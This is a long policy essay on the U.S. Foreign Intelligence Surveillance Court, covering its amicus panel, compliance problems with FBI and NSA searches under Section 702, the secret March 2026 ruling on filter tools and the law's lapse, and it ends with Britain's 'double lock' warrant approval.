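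The last objection applies to questions of fact but mostly not to questions of law. An advocate in the shipyard engineer's case couldn't ask him why he had met a foreign officer, and might miss the innocent explanation. But an advocate can argue without a client that "relevant" doesn't cover every phone record in the country.

Attorney General Griffin Bell had already raised the objection about candor in 1978, when he told senators that the government would share fewer secrets in an adversarial hearing. The objection assumes that the government is candid when it appears alone, and Bates's own 2011 opinion gave good reason to doubt that. Officials might still have said even less in front of an opponent.

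According to a March 2014 Congressional Research Service report, giving a public advocate the right to appeal might violate Article III, because a party normally needs a personal stake in a case to appeal it and the advocate has none. Bates later told Congress that he preferred a milder House plan, and most of that plan became law in 2015.

### The compromise of 2015

| Question | What the 2015 law provides | Where it leaves room |
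|---|---|---|
| Who serves? | The presiding judges designate at least five people who are eligible for security clearances | Expertise in privacy qualifies, but so does expertise in intelligence collection |
| When must a judge appoint one? | When an application presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law" | The judge decides whether it does, and can find an appointment "not appropriate" |
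| When may a judge appoint one? | In any other case, and the judge can choose someone outside the panel | The judge has complete discretion |
| What does an amicus argue? | Arguments for privacy and civil liberties, technical information, or anything else relevant | An amicus need not oppose the government |
| What may an amicus see? | The applications, precedents and other papers that the court considers relevant | The executive branch still controls access to secrets, and an amicus needs the court's permission to consult a colleague on the panel |
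| Can an amicus appeal? | No | The judge can refer a question to the Court of Review |

The FISC relied on the words "not appropriate" in its first decision under the new law, in June 2015. The government wanted to keep collecting records under Section 215 even though the section had briefly lapsed. Judge F. Dennis Saylor accepted that the legal question was significant and probably novel, but he did not appoint an amicus because he thought one was "not appropriate" when a question was "capable of only a single reasonable or rational outcome". He suggested in a footnote that expense or delay might also justify not appointing one.

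Patel and Koreh object that Saylor confused "not appropriate" with "not necessary". Congress had already decided that novel questions made an amicus necessary, and left judges to consider whether something else made one unsuitable. His reading is also flawed in practice, because a question often looks simple to someone who has heard only one answer to it, so judges may be least likely to ask for an amicus when they most need one.

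The judges filled the panel mainly with former government lawyers. By 2021 four of its five members had worked at the Justice Department, although one of them, Marc Zwillinger, had also represented Yahoo in its fight against the 2007 law. One amicus told Chin that the judges had few candidates because they had 180 days to find people outside government who had high-level clearances and knew the subject. John Cline, the only original member with significant experience of defending people in these cases, resigned in December 2017 after two years in which the court gave him no cases.

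In April 2024, Congress required the judges to appoint at least one panel member whenever the government submits a Section 702 certification or its rules for review, whether or not the legal questions are new. The judges can still decline if they find an appointment "not appropriate" or think it would probably cause "undue delay". The change made appointments the normal practice, rather than the exception, in the cases that affect the most people. But Section 702 lapsed two years later, so the new rule will presumably have little to apply to unless Congress revives the program.

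### How often the judges ask

The courts' annual reports give the number of amicus appointments and the number of times the government withdrew or rewrote a request after a judge said an amicus might be needed.

| Year | Applications | Amicus appointments | Requests withdrawn or rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,010 | 4 | A few, 2015–16 combined |
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1 | A few, 2015–16 combined |
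| 2017 | 1,614 | 0 | 3 |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 9 | 1 |
| 2019 | 1,010 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 579 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 352 | 7 | 0 |

(The total for 2024 leaves out Section 702 certifications.)

These figures overstate how often judges use amici, because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts each person separately and counts the same person again if the case goes to the Court of Review. The nine appointments in 2018 came from three matters. The seven in 2024 went to five people: Zwillinger, David Kris, Amy Jeffress, W. Kirby Mayo and Steven Lane. The judges never found that year that an amicus would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The published figures don't show whether an amicus prompted any of the changes the judges made to that year's Section 702 certifications.

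Most wiretap requests raise no new legal question, so a low number of amicus appointments isn't a fault in itself. The more worrying cases are those where the question was plainly new and the judge heard only the government. In December 2015, Judge Thomas Hogan handled the first request under the law that replaced bulk collection of phone records. That law let the NSA start from a suspect's number and collect the records of people up to two steps removed. Hogan decided that the government needed grounds for suspicion only about the first number, and he didn't consider appointing an amicus on that point. No one asked how the NSA would decide which numbers were connected to the first.

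In her 2017 ruling on Section 702, Judge Rosemary Collyer neither appointed an amicus nor made the finding that the law requires of a judge who declines to appoint one. This is harder to excuse, because her six-month delay would have given an outside lawyer ample time. Besides approving the program, she lifted the ban on searching upstream Internet messages for information about Americans, which NSA analysts had been breaking. She reasoned, perhaps correctly, that the agency would now collect far fewer irrelevant messages.

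### The same request in 2015 and 2018

An amicus made the same proposal to the FISC twice, and the court rejected it the first time and accepted it the second. The two cases are the best available evidence of what an amicus can achieve.

In 2015 Hogan appointed Jeffress, a former national security prosecutor, to examine the rules under which FBI agents searched messages collected under Section 702 for information about Americans. An agent could then search for an American's email address without recording why, while NSA and CIA staff had to write down the facts that justified such a search. Jeffress argued that the FBI's rules were unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment without a similar record, but she didn't ask the court to require a warrant.

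Hogan rejected Jeffress's argument. Agencies could lawfully keep evidence of a crime that they came across in the messages, so he thought it would be odd to forbid them to look for it. He also considered the government's security interest very strong and noted that searches about ordinary crimes "rarely, if ever" returned Section 702 messages. Earlier judges had approved similar rules since 2009. Jeffress tried to show that the new rules differed from the FBI's 2011 rules, which the court had approved, but she had to acknowledge in her brief that she had no access to the 2011 rules.

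Hogan wouldn't strike down the rules over a hypothetical problem, but he did make her a concession by ordering the FBI to report each time an agent reviewed an American's messages after a search that wasn't for foreign intelligence. He wrote that he wanted to "reassure" himself that the risk was as small as the government claimed.

By 2018 the government had disclosed at least 78,475 FBI searches from 2017 and 2018 that didn't meet the required standard. In March 2017, against the advice of its own general counsel, the FBI had searched for 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and systems. Judge James Boasberg appointed Jeffress again, along with John Cella, a colleague from her law firm, and Jonathan Cedarbaum, a former senior Justice Department lawyer.

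The amici won two of their arguments. The first concerned a January 2018 law that required agencies to record "each United States person query term". The FBI recorded every search but did not mark which ones were for Americans. The government argued that Congress must have accepted this, because the same law required the department's inspector general to study what prevented the FBI from counting such searches. The amici answered that Congress had imposed a new duty and ordered a study of how the FBI carried it out. Boasberg thought they had "the better of the exchange".

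The amici's second success was the requirement for written justification that Jeffress had proposed in 2015. Boasberg held that the FBI's rules, as agents applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The amici first wanted agents to write down their reasons before running a search. At the hearing they accepted a weaker version, which Boasberg adopted, requiring agents to do so only before reading the contents of any messages the search found.

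The government appealed. In July 2019 the Court of Review agreed that the FBI had to record its searches for Americans separately. It didn't rule on whether the old search rules were unlawful, since the FBI had to rewrite them anyway, but it endorsed the written justification. The FBI complied, and the FISC approved its revised rules in September.

Boasberg might well have ruled against the FBI without the amici, given the tens of thousands of improper searches. The wording of the 2018 law was also clear, and Patel and Koreh concede that a ruling the other way on the records would have been hard to justify. Still, the government defended its reading all the way through an appeal, and without the amici the judges would have heard no other. The amici's clearest contribution was to the remedy, because a lawyer had already worked out a solution and argued for it when the court finally had evidence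 of a serious problem.

The remedy was also small. The Court of Review called it "ministerial" and thought that agents might comply by ticking one of several prepared reasons. It didn't end the trouble, since the widespread violations that the FISC described in April 2022 came to light after the requirement took effect. The separate records were probably more useful, because without them it would have been hard to establish how sharply the FBI's searches for Americans later fell.

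The amici lost on the largest question. They argued that searching stored messages for information about an American is an intrusion of its own, which the Fourth Amendment requires a court to judge separately. Boasberg instead weighed the program as a whole. His approach made it easier to let the FBI's "batch" searches stand, in which agents could look up everyone at a company because one unknown employee was under suspicion. The amici couldn't appeal. In December 2019 the Second Circuit, which had heard from a convicted man's lawyers as well as the government, adopted the view Boasberg had rejected.

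In January 2020, after the inspector general's report on Carter Page, Boasberg asked Kris to assess the FBI's plans for making its applications more accurate. Kris wrote that they did "not go far enough". He wanted the field agent in charge of an investigation to vouch for the facts, the court to hear about disciplinary cases, and the Justice Department to audit more applications. The government accepted only the first proposal. Boasberg ordered the first and most of the second. He did not require more audits, the proposal most likely to reveal whether the other changes worked, but asked the department to describe the ones it already did.

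### What the two studies can establish

Patel and Koreh reviewed the first five years of the 2015 law to see whether the court had appointed amici in the cases that mattered, and whether it had then become less willing to side with the government. They knew of 17 appointments in what they count as 13 cases. The government had released rulings in nine of those cases and amicus briefs in six. They call the record "mixed at best". Judges mostly rejected arguments based on ordinary courts' rulings, were reluctant to revisit their own rulings, and gave little weight to privacy risks until they had proof of abuse.

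Both researchers have worked at the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, and they judge the court by what reformers hoped for. A reader who thinks the government was usually right about the law could accept all their findings and still conclude that the judges ruled correctly. The evidence is also selective, because executive branch officials decide which rulings to release and what to black out.

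Chin studied the same question through interviews. He contacted all seven lawyers who had served on the panel, and others whom the court had appointed for particular cases. Six current or former amici agreed to talk, as did two former judges and three former senior government lawyers. Their answers on delay count against Bates. James Baker, the FBI's general counsel from 2014 to 2017, said that the limited use of amici had not "substantially interfered" with intelligence collection. Robert Litt, who had been the top lawyer at ODNI, saw no downside. In the 2015 review of Section 702, the government itself had said that another 60 to 90 days for an amicus would be consistent with national security. This is good evidence about yearly reviews, which are already slow, but weak evidence about urgent wiretaps, where judges have hardly used amici.

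The amici who were interviewed also disagreed about their job. Two saw themselves as representing the public's privacy and civil liberties. Two others thought they should tell the judge what they believed the law to be, and one compared the role to "a law clerk advising a judge". A fifth favored a mixture. So a judge who appoints an amicus may get a second neutral opinion instead of someone arguing the other side. That can still be useful, but it isn't what Robertson meant by choosing between adversaries. A neutral adviser also lacks the incentive that, in economists' view, makes advocates useful.

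Practical obstacles made it harder for amici to oppose the government. In the early years, an amicus could read the secret papers only in a Justice Department conference room that closed at five. The judges later gave amici a suite at the federal courthouse that was open at all hours. But amici told Chin that they still had no research staff, and that the court had at least once refused to let an amicus consult another panel member. One amicus did claim an advantage over the department's lawyers, who "weren't used to someone being on the other side of the lectern".

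Chin concludes, like Patel and Koreh, that amici have had a limited effect on privacy and civil liberties, but his conclusion rests largely on their reading of the cases, so the two studies aren't independent on this point. Neither study could compare a ruling with the one the judge would have made alone. Counting how often amici win doesn't solve this, because judges appoint them in unusual cases, which the government might be more likely to lose anyway.

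The FISC could test this better, with little extra work, if judges wrote down their provisional view of the government's draft before reading the amicus's brief. A researcher with a security clearance could then compare that view with the final ruling. Twenty or so of these comparisons would probably be better evidence of whether amici change judges' minds than all the published opinions.

### Requests that the government takes back

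The prospect of an amicus may also influence the government. Between 2017 and 2020, the government withdrew or rewrote seven requests after a judge raised the possibility of appointing one. The published appointments suggest that amici took part in at most six matters about surveillance requests in the same four years. Other appointments involved matters such as a dispute over publishing the court's opinions and Kris's review of the FBI's reforms. The prospect of an amicus may therefore have affected about as many requests as actual amici did.

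Whether this protected anyone depends on what happened next, which the public reports leave out. Suppose the FBI asks to use a new tracking technique against 50 people, the judge mentions an amicus, and the FBI drops the technique. If the judge would otherwise have approved it, the prospect of an opponent has spared 50 people from being tracked with it. But the FBI might get the same information under a power that doesn't need the court's approval, or rewrite the request so that it raises no new question and do almost the same thing. One amicus whom Chin interviewed thought the government might have feared losing the argument or having to show its secrets to an outsider.

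The second possibility would partly support Bates's warning about candor, because the government would be keeping a technique from the court to stop an amicus from seeing it. The target would be better off than if the government had concealed the facts and got the order anyway, but the judge would know less about what the agencies can do.

Withdrawals also create a problem for future cases. Patel and Koreh point out that a government which withdraws its doubtful requests never receives a ruling against them. The court's case law then contains mostly rulings on what the government may do and very little about what it may not. A later judge or amicus would find no precedent against the technique in a withdrawn request. For these reasons, a withdrawal should count as influence only if someone can confirm that the surveillance didn't go ahead in another form. In most cases, a short follow-up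 report to the court six months later would be enough to confirm this.

### Proposals for a stronger advocate

The most successful attempt to widen the role was an amendment by Senators Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy, which passed the Senate by a large majority in May 2020. It would have called for an amicus in cases that raised serious First Amendment concerns or involved political candidates, religious groups or the news media, as well as in reviews of new technology and of whole programs. Amici could have read all the court's past rulings without redactions, asked for the documents behind the facts in an application, raised privacy issues the judge hadn't asked about, and sought review in the higher courts. The bill it amended collapsed in the House after President Trump threatened to veto it. Four years later, Congress adopted one of these ideas, the appointment of amici in Section 702 reviews.

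The Justice Department objected that the amendment would give amici too much access to the FBI's files, and that foreign governments might share less intelligence as a result. Chin makes nearly the opposite complaint, that judges could still have declined to appoint an amicus by finding it "not appropriate". He expected them to do so often, because a former FISC judge had told him that amici were "completely unnecessary" in most cases.

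Other proposals would have stopped judges from choosing when to involve amici, the outside advisers to the court. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced bills in 2020 to let amici see every document the court receives and raise any issue at any time. Representative Chris Stewart wanted an amicus to take part in every first request to surveil an identifiable American. Baker thought amici would have to become full-time government employees to read so many applications. He also warned that including them in the constant calls and emails between the Justice Department and the court's staff would cause major delays.

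Cline didn't think an outside lawyer would have caught the errors in the Page applications, because an amicus can't interview an informant or send out investigators, and so must take the government's facts "pretty much at face value", as the court does. Several other amici agreed. But three told Chin that an experienced litigator can often tell which parts of an account are weakly supported, and can press the government to explain them. In Page's case, such a lawyer might have asked whether the FBI had spoken to Steele's main source, and what the source had said. By the later renewals, a truthful answer would have badly damaged the government's case, but the official answering could have given one only if they knew what the source had said.

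Chin would have a permanent special advocate argue against the government in cases with new legal questions, in yearly program reviews, and in the few individual cases that touch on politics, religion or the press. For ordinary wiretaps, the advocate would wait until the judge had ruled, then check a random sample of approved applications. This would avoid most of the delay that Baker feared, and the search for omissions would fall to someone who wants to find them. It would not protect the first person the FBI wrongly wiretaps, and it would work only if Congress let the advocate read the FBI's own case files, which the executive branch has guarded more closely than anything it shows the court.

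## Whether secret rulings are obeyed and become known

When a court orders a factory to stop dumping waste in a river, the neighbors who won the order will notice the next spill and go back to the judge. But the people protected by the FISC's orders don't know the orders exist, so a judge normally learns of a breach from the agency responsible or from the Justice Department. The consequences then depend on the judge's powers and on whether anyone else learns of the breach.

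### What a judge can do about a breach

A judge's mildest response to noncompliance is to demand reports. In a Section 702 case, the judge can also order the government to fix its rules. The Court of Review wrote in 2019 that how agencies have carried out their current rules can be relevant to whether the proposed ones are lawful, so a poor record can count against the next approval. A judge can restrict who may search the data, as Reggie Walton did in 2009 after the NSA misdescribed its alert list.

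The court can hold a company in contempt for defying an order to hand over messages, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials seem less likely to face contempt. The 1978 act, as amended, preserves the court's inherent power to enforce its orders. Walton raised the possibility of contempt over the alert list but restricted the NSA's searches instead. The court has apparently never publicly held an official in contempt.

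The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's opinion of March 18, 2025, on Section 702 gives a good idea of which powers the judges use in practice. Because of a coding error in 2020, the FBI had kept more than 72 million items it should have deleted, some of them from Section 702. Its staff had opened 130,514 items after their deletion date and passed on information from them 193 times. After the NSA changed its reporting system, its late notices about targets who might be in the United States, or who turned out to be Americans, rose from 63 in one three-month period to 889 in the next. The judge ordered further reports on both problems and renewed the program for a year.

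The same opinion describes a longer argument with the NSA. One of the agency's systems let analysts search Section 702 messages using identifiers it had chosen for surveillance under a presidential order, without confirming that each search met the stricter Section 702 standard. The judge called an earlier response "insufficient" and told the government to consider suspending the practice. The government replied that suspension would "significantly degrade" the NSA's work. In December 2024 it filed what it called a final notice, concluding that the searches were lawful. The judge found that the evidence didn't fully support this conclusion and set a new deadline for an explanation.

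After an earlier ruling, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2023), a digital rights group, complained that the court gave the FBI "all-but-endless do-overs". The description fits much of the 2025 opinion. But the same judge had been firmer a month before, when the government proposed a new Section 702 program aimed at the drug trade. The program could target people with no link to a foreign power. The judge thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected would have no foreign intelligence value, and many of those might concern Americans. The judge ruled that the proposed rules for searching and sharing the messages violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and suggested improvements.

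The contrast makes sense given how much disruption each refusal would cause. Nobody yet relied on the drug program, but the government says that more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on the existing Section 702 collection, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Officials would struggle to believe a judge who threatened to stop all of that collection over late paperwork. A threat to switch off one tool, or to limit who can use it, is easier to believe and so probably more useful.

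### The FBI's list of names

Suppose the FBI agent in Cleveland wants to read the Ohio sales manager's email. He needs a written reason and approval to query the database for her address. But the FBI also had a filter tool that let him open the case file on the Dubai broker, pick the sales manager from a list of people who had been in touch with the broker, and read her messages.

Justice Department reviewers learned of the tool in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). In September the FISC ordered the government to report on whether using the tool counted as querying. The department answered in February 2025 that it did, because picking a name ran a new search of the raw messages rather than sorting the results of an old one. It also told the court that it didn't have the historical data to judge whether those searches had followed the rules. The FBI switched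 the tool off at the department's direction and promised to notify the court and explain itself if it wanted to switch the tool back on.

The Brennan Center gives a harsher account, stating that the FBI didn't count or audit the searches for Americans that agents made with the tool, and that agents didn't record their reasons or get approval. The court's own description of the tool doesn't go that far, but if the FBI had kept proper records, the department could presumably have checked them.

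If the broker has 40,000 messages, no agent will read them all, and the filter makes it practical to single out the sales manager. If he has only 50, it is fair to argue that an agent who may read all of his mail would have come across her messages anyway. Congress wrote the rules on queries because it was worried about agents singling out Americans, and a list of names lets them do that as well as a search box does.

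The tool also weakens the best evidence that the FBI has reformed. The court noted that in reviews of 17 FBI field divisions, only 171 of 19,364 searches (0.9 percent) had failed the legal standard, although the figure in one division was 11.6 percent. In a newer audit that Congress requires of every search for an American, 31 of 4,732 (about 0.7 percent) had failed. But auditors can only check searches they know about. If agents had made another 1,000 searches for Americans with the filter, and a fifth of those were improper, the true failure rate would have been 4 percent, about six times as high. The real numbers are unknown and will probably remain so because the data was lost.

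### The ruling of March 17, 2026

The court returned to filter tools a year later, and although the government has not published that ruling, its existence is public. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the chair and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in April that the Justice Department had delivered to Congress a classified opinion dated March 17. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reproduces their letter. Wyden also said in the Senate that the court had let surveillance continue until March 2027.

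The judge's objections are known mainly from press reports. The *New York Times* reported on April 9 that the judge had criticized the tools several agencies use to process raw messages, and had ordered the agencies to re-engineer them. The American Prospect (2026) says the *Times* had obtained unclassified talking points that the administration sent to members of Congress. An anonymous source for Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* also described concerns about filters at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. Nextgov/FCW couldn't confirm the most important detail in the *Times* story, that the court treats narrowing a foreigner's messages to an American's as a search for the American.

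The reports don't make clear whether the agencies disobeyed the court or merely disagreed with it. The Brennan Center calls the new tools a continuation of "systemic violations" and thinks the Justice Department had approved them. Wyden, who has read the ruling, wrote of "major compliance problems" in an April 13 letter to colleagues (Wyden 2026). The administration's talking points are much milder, describing a "proposed approach" to certain technical tools that "could present deficiencies". This wording suggests that officials had explained at least some of the tools to the judge and lost an argument about what counts as a query. Both accounts could be true, since an agency can ask for approval of a tool that its analysts are already using.

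The government had until April 16 to fix the problems or appeal. It chose to appeal, according to one anonymous source in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power*, and a senator later confirmed this in a speech in the Congressional Record. By early December, no decision on the appeal appeared to be public. The Court of Review should have decided by about mid-June whether the agencies had to fix their tools while the appeal was pending, but any such decision is also secret.

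### The law lapsed and the surveillance continued

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, but Congress extended it to April 30. That day, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026), Wyden proposed another three weeks on condition that the government declassify the March ruling. He argued that Congress should not vote on the program "while Americans are left in the dark". Cotton objected, and Congress passed a 45-day extension instead. As a concession to Wyden, Cotton and Warner agreed to ask the administration to release the ruling within 15 days, according to The Intercept (2026).

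The administration ignored the request. When the 15 days were up, Senator Wyden's office complained about this in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*. Section 702 lapsed on June 12.

Very little changed for the companies and the agencies. Transition rules that Congress wrote in advance keep existing orders and directives in force until they expire, and the FISC keeps its authority over them. Two companies had warned in 2024 that they would stop cooperating if the law lapsed. A company that tried this would probably lose, because the FISC ruled in 2008 that it could enforce directives issued under the temporary 2007 law after that law had expired.

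The program has therefore depended on the March ruling since June. The public can't read that ruling, which the privacy group EPIC calls "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive".

The government was supposed to publish the ruling by September 13, 180 days after the judge issued it. In July, Attorney General Todd Blanche answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would declassify it by the deadline, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarizes a *WIRED* report. On October 26, *WIRED* reported on a letter in which Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded, by November 6, the names of the officials responsible. On November 24, EPIC sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. The ruling was still unpublished on December 4.

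The 180 days ran out by October 27 even if they are counted, as officials might argue, from the start of their review rather than from the date of the ruling. Cotton and Warner wrote in their letter of April 30 that the review was already under way.

The administration may have a better reason for the delay, such as the pending appeal, but it didn't answer *WIRED*'s questions. It is hard to see why the whole opinion must stay secret when, in 2025, the government published a description of the FBI's first filter, including its drop-down menu, and blacked out only the system's name. Knowing that FBI agents can pick names from a list is of little use to a foreign spy, but it gives Americans who write to foreigners important information about their own privacy.

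### Secret opinions as secret law

A secret order to wiretap the shipyard engineer affects him and the people he talks to, while a secret opinion on what "relevant" or "query" means settles what agencies may do to everyone. *Misc. 13-02 Reply Brief in Support* (2013), filed with the FISC by groups that wanted its opinions published, made this distinction. The groups argued that the court no longer just approved particular targets, and that its rulings on the scope of surveillance powers should be as public as any other court's.

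Bolinder (2021), writing for a conservative advocacy group, made a similar argument in *Unlikely allies ask U.S. Supreme Court to hear case on "secret law"*. He wrote that people should know the rules that apply to them and their government, and that a hidden body of law is "offensive to our constitutional system". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Secret rulings can also leave members of Congress voting to renew a statute without knowing how judges have interpreted it. The ACLU, which had seen only press accounts of an earlier FISC ruling on calls between foreigners, argued that Congress shouldn't write the disputed power into law before anyone knew why the judge had objected. Wyden made nearly the same complaint in 2026.

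The political theorist Rahul Sagar makes the most general version of this argument in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). Judges and legislators who oversee secret programs depend on the executive branch for information and usually lack the expertise to dispute its claims about the harm disclosure would cause. They also work in secret, so the public can't tell whether they are doing it well. Adding another secret overseer would only recreate the problem. Sagar reluctantly concludes that citizens have to rely heavily on officials who leak, even though leakers are unelected, have only partial information, and may be acting on grudges.

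The FISC's history gives him a good deal of support. The public learned of President Bush's warrantless wiretapping, the bulk collection of phone records and the March 2026 ruling from newspapers. Senators who already knew could do little. Mother Jones' *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (2013) reports that Wyden and Senator Mark Udall gave only "vague warnings" about surveillance they thought improper, because the details were classified. In July 2012 Wyden got permission to reveal that the court had at least once found some Section 702 collection unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The public knew little else about John Bates's 2011 ruling until the following summer.

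### What the duty to publish has achieved

Defenders of the court can reply that this describes the system before reform. In 2015 Congress required the government to review the court's significant opinions for release and publish as much of them as it could. Congress added the 180-day deadline in 2024. Since then, outsiders have learned of many breaches from the court's own opinions.

| Ruling | Issued | Published | Delay |
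|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's bundled messages | October 2011 | August 2013 | 22 months |
| FBI searches without written reasons | October 2018 | October 2019 | Nearly 12 months |
| FBI searches for donors and protesters | April 2022 | May 2023 | 13 months |
| Refusal of a new FBI technique | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 months |
| The FBI's first filter tool | March 2025 | September 2025 | 6 months |
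| Filter tools at several agencies | March 2026 | Not by December 4, 2026 | Over 8 months |

(The October 2019 release also included the Court of Review's decision in the same case, according to Benger, Chertoff and colleagues (2019), in *Summary*.)

The government published the first filter ruling 178 days after the judge signed it, within the 180-day deadline. This suggests that officials took the deadline seriously in 2025 and could meet it. Eight months isn't a long delay compared with those for the earlier rulings, but it matters more this time because the opinion is overdue, the program depends on it, and Congress is deciding whether to bring the program back.

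The table also suggests a limit to Sagar's argument. Leaks revealed whole programs that the public hadn't heard of, but the ways agencies broke the rules within known programs mostly became public through official publication. Reporters would have had trouble producing an account as detailed as the 2025 opinion, which gives error rates by field division. The duty to publish is of little use against a program that officials never bring to the court. Even for rulings it is weak, because the officials whom an opinion embarrasses decide when to release it, and they faced no automatic penalty when they missed the deadline. An ordinary judge may order the release in EPIC's lawsuit, but the government can argue to that judge that the opinion must stay classified.

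In principle, members of Congress can read rulings before they are published. The Justice Department gave them the March ruling within weeks. On June 3 Wyden (2026) told fellow senators that a classified letter describing the court's findings was available to them and their cleared staff in the Senate's secure offices. Senator Dick Durbin read it and, VPNLab.io reports, told other senators in June that the ruling would change how they thought about the surveillance law and Americans' rights.

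Senators who have read a ruling can take it into account when they vote, which makes this kind of access more valuable than critics sometimes allow. But they can't explain those votes to their constituents or openly debate colleagues who disagree. Constituents also can't tell which senators have read the ruling.

The best argument for secrecy is that some of it is unavoidable. FPRI's *Why So Secret?* (2018) links the court's secrecy to the "unique fragility" of intelligence from communications, since a target who learns how an agency listens can switch to another channel. That is a good reason to black out a company's name or an interception method, but a much weaker reason to withhold the court's definition of a query.

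### Other watchers

Like the FISC, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, is meant to notice abuses. It can also consider whether surveillance is worth having at all, which a judge generally can't. The Board found little value in the bulk phone records program, and in 2023 a majority of its members recommended requiring FISC approval for searches for Americans in Section 702 data.

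In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, too few for a quorum, so the board could no longer open investigations or issue reports in its own name. Two of the three sued, and in May 2025 Reggie Walton, a federal judge who had left the FISC years earlier, ruled their removal unlawful. An appeals court suspended his ruling that summer. Despite its faults, the FISC has proved harder to disable than the board, because its judges have life tenure and a President can't dismiss them.

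The Justice Department's Inspector General has his own investigators and can examine the FBI's records directly. VPNLab.io reports that his office's October 2025 review of FBI searches found a compliance rate of 98.6 percent but could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past". The Senate Republican Leader's office (2026) circulated a *Wall Street Journal* editorial that cited the review as a sign that the 2024 reforms "appear to be working". The reforms may well be working for searches that agents make through the ordinary search box. Searches made with the filters are a separate problem, because they never enter the records used to calculate compliance rates.

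Official statistics are useful mainly for prompting questions. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, up 34 percent from 5,518 the year before but still far fewer than in earlier years. Sensitive searches, which cover subjects such as politicians and journalists, more than tripled, according to the senator's speech in the Congressional Record. Searches that the FBI attributed to prosecutors' duty to give defendants helpful evidence rose from 113 to 1,083. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that either the FBI had become much more careful about defendants' rights or its agents were misusing the exception. She suspects misuse. The published figures can't show which is true, but an inspector could probably find out in a few weeks by picking 50 of those searches at random and checking whether each matched a real criminal case.

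### Expiry dates

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that the government would have to come back and justify it. A reformer normally needs majorities in both chambers and the President's signature to restrict a program, but when a law is about to expire, its supporters need the votes to renew it. Without the April deadline, Wyden would have had little to bargain with, and Cotton and Warner might never have asked for the ruling's release.

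The lapse itself is weaker evidence that lawmakers were holding the agencies to account, because members who had never thought about filter tools could have helped to end the program. *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the lapse to a standoff over privacy and over who would lead the intelligence agencies. A post in Masnick and Cushing's *backdoor searches* series on the technology blog Techdirt blames President Trump for tying the renewal to an unrelated voting bill.

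An expiry date also doesn't stop collection immediately. The court's yearly approval came a month before the law was due to expire, so collection could continue for nine months after the lapse. The timing wasn't necessarily a tactic, because the previous two approvals also came in March or early April. But an administration that expects to lose a vote has a strong reason to get a new approval first. Congress could prevent this by making court approvals end when the law does, perhaps with 60 days for an orderly shutdown.

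Exceptions can keep an expired law in use for much longer. Section 215, the source of the bulk phone records program, expired in March 2020, but the FBI may still use it for investigations that began, or offenses that allegedly happened, before then. The American Prospect reports that the number of unique identifiers in records collected under it rose 324 percent in 2025, to a record high of more than 268,000. "Something is very wrong there," Goitein said. The figure is less conclusive than it looks, since a single order can bring in records about many people, and the government made only three business records requests that year.

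If Congress doesn't renew a power, officials can also look for authority elsewhere. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley urged the administration, in a letter described by the Congressional Research Service, to prepare, "if necessary", an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. The letter doesn't establish that anyone drafted such an order, but one could allow some of the surveillance to proceed without a judge, as it did before 1978.

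The administration would prefer to have the law renewed. In November the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore it, and some members of both parties hoped to do so before the new Congress took over in January, possibly by attaching it to the annual defense bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that supporters wanted to act before January although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program. EFF and more than 25 other groups called the plan "a serious procedural and substantive failure". By November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to add the renewal to the defense bill. If they do, members who object to the filters will have to vote against the whole bill to register their objection, and most of the public will still not know what the judge found.

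## Reviewers in other countries who must approve surveillance in advance

Much of the FISC's trouble comes from relying on the agencies to report their own breaches. Several other democracies also require independent approval before certain secret surveillance starts, but their systems differ in other ways. In Britain, the office that approves a warrant can send inspectors to read the files afterwards. The Dutch panel includes a technologist, a privacy representative attends Sweden's intelligence court, and a Canadian commissioner publishes his decisions.

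### Britain: the office that approves also inspects

Suppose the shipyard engineer lived in Plymouth, and MI5, the domestic security service, wanted to tap his phone. MI5 would apply to the Home Secretary, who would have to decide that the tap was necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, would then review that decision. Except in an emergency, MI5 couldn't start until the commissioner approved. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, calls this two-stage approval the "double lock".

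The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires commissioners to review the minister's decision roughly as a court would review a decision by any official. In principle, they ask whether the minister could lawfully reach the decision, not whether they would have made the same one. If a commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide instead. At the FISC, the government would have to appeal.

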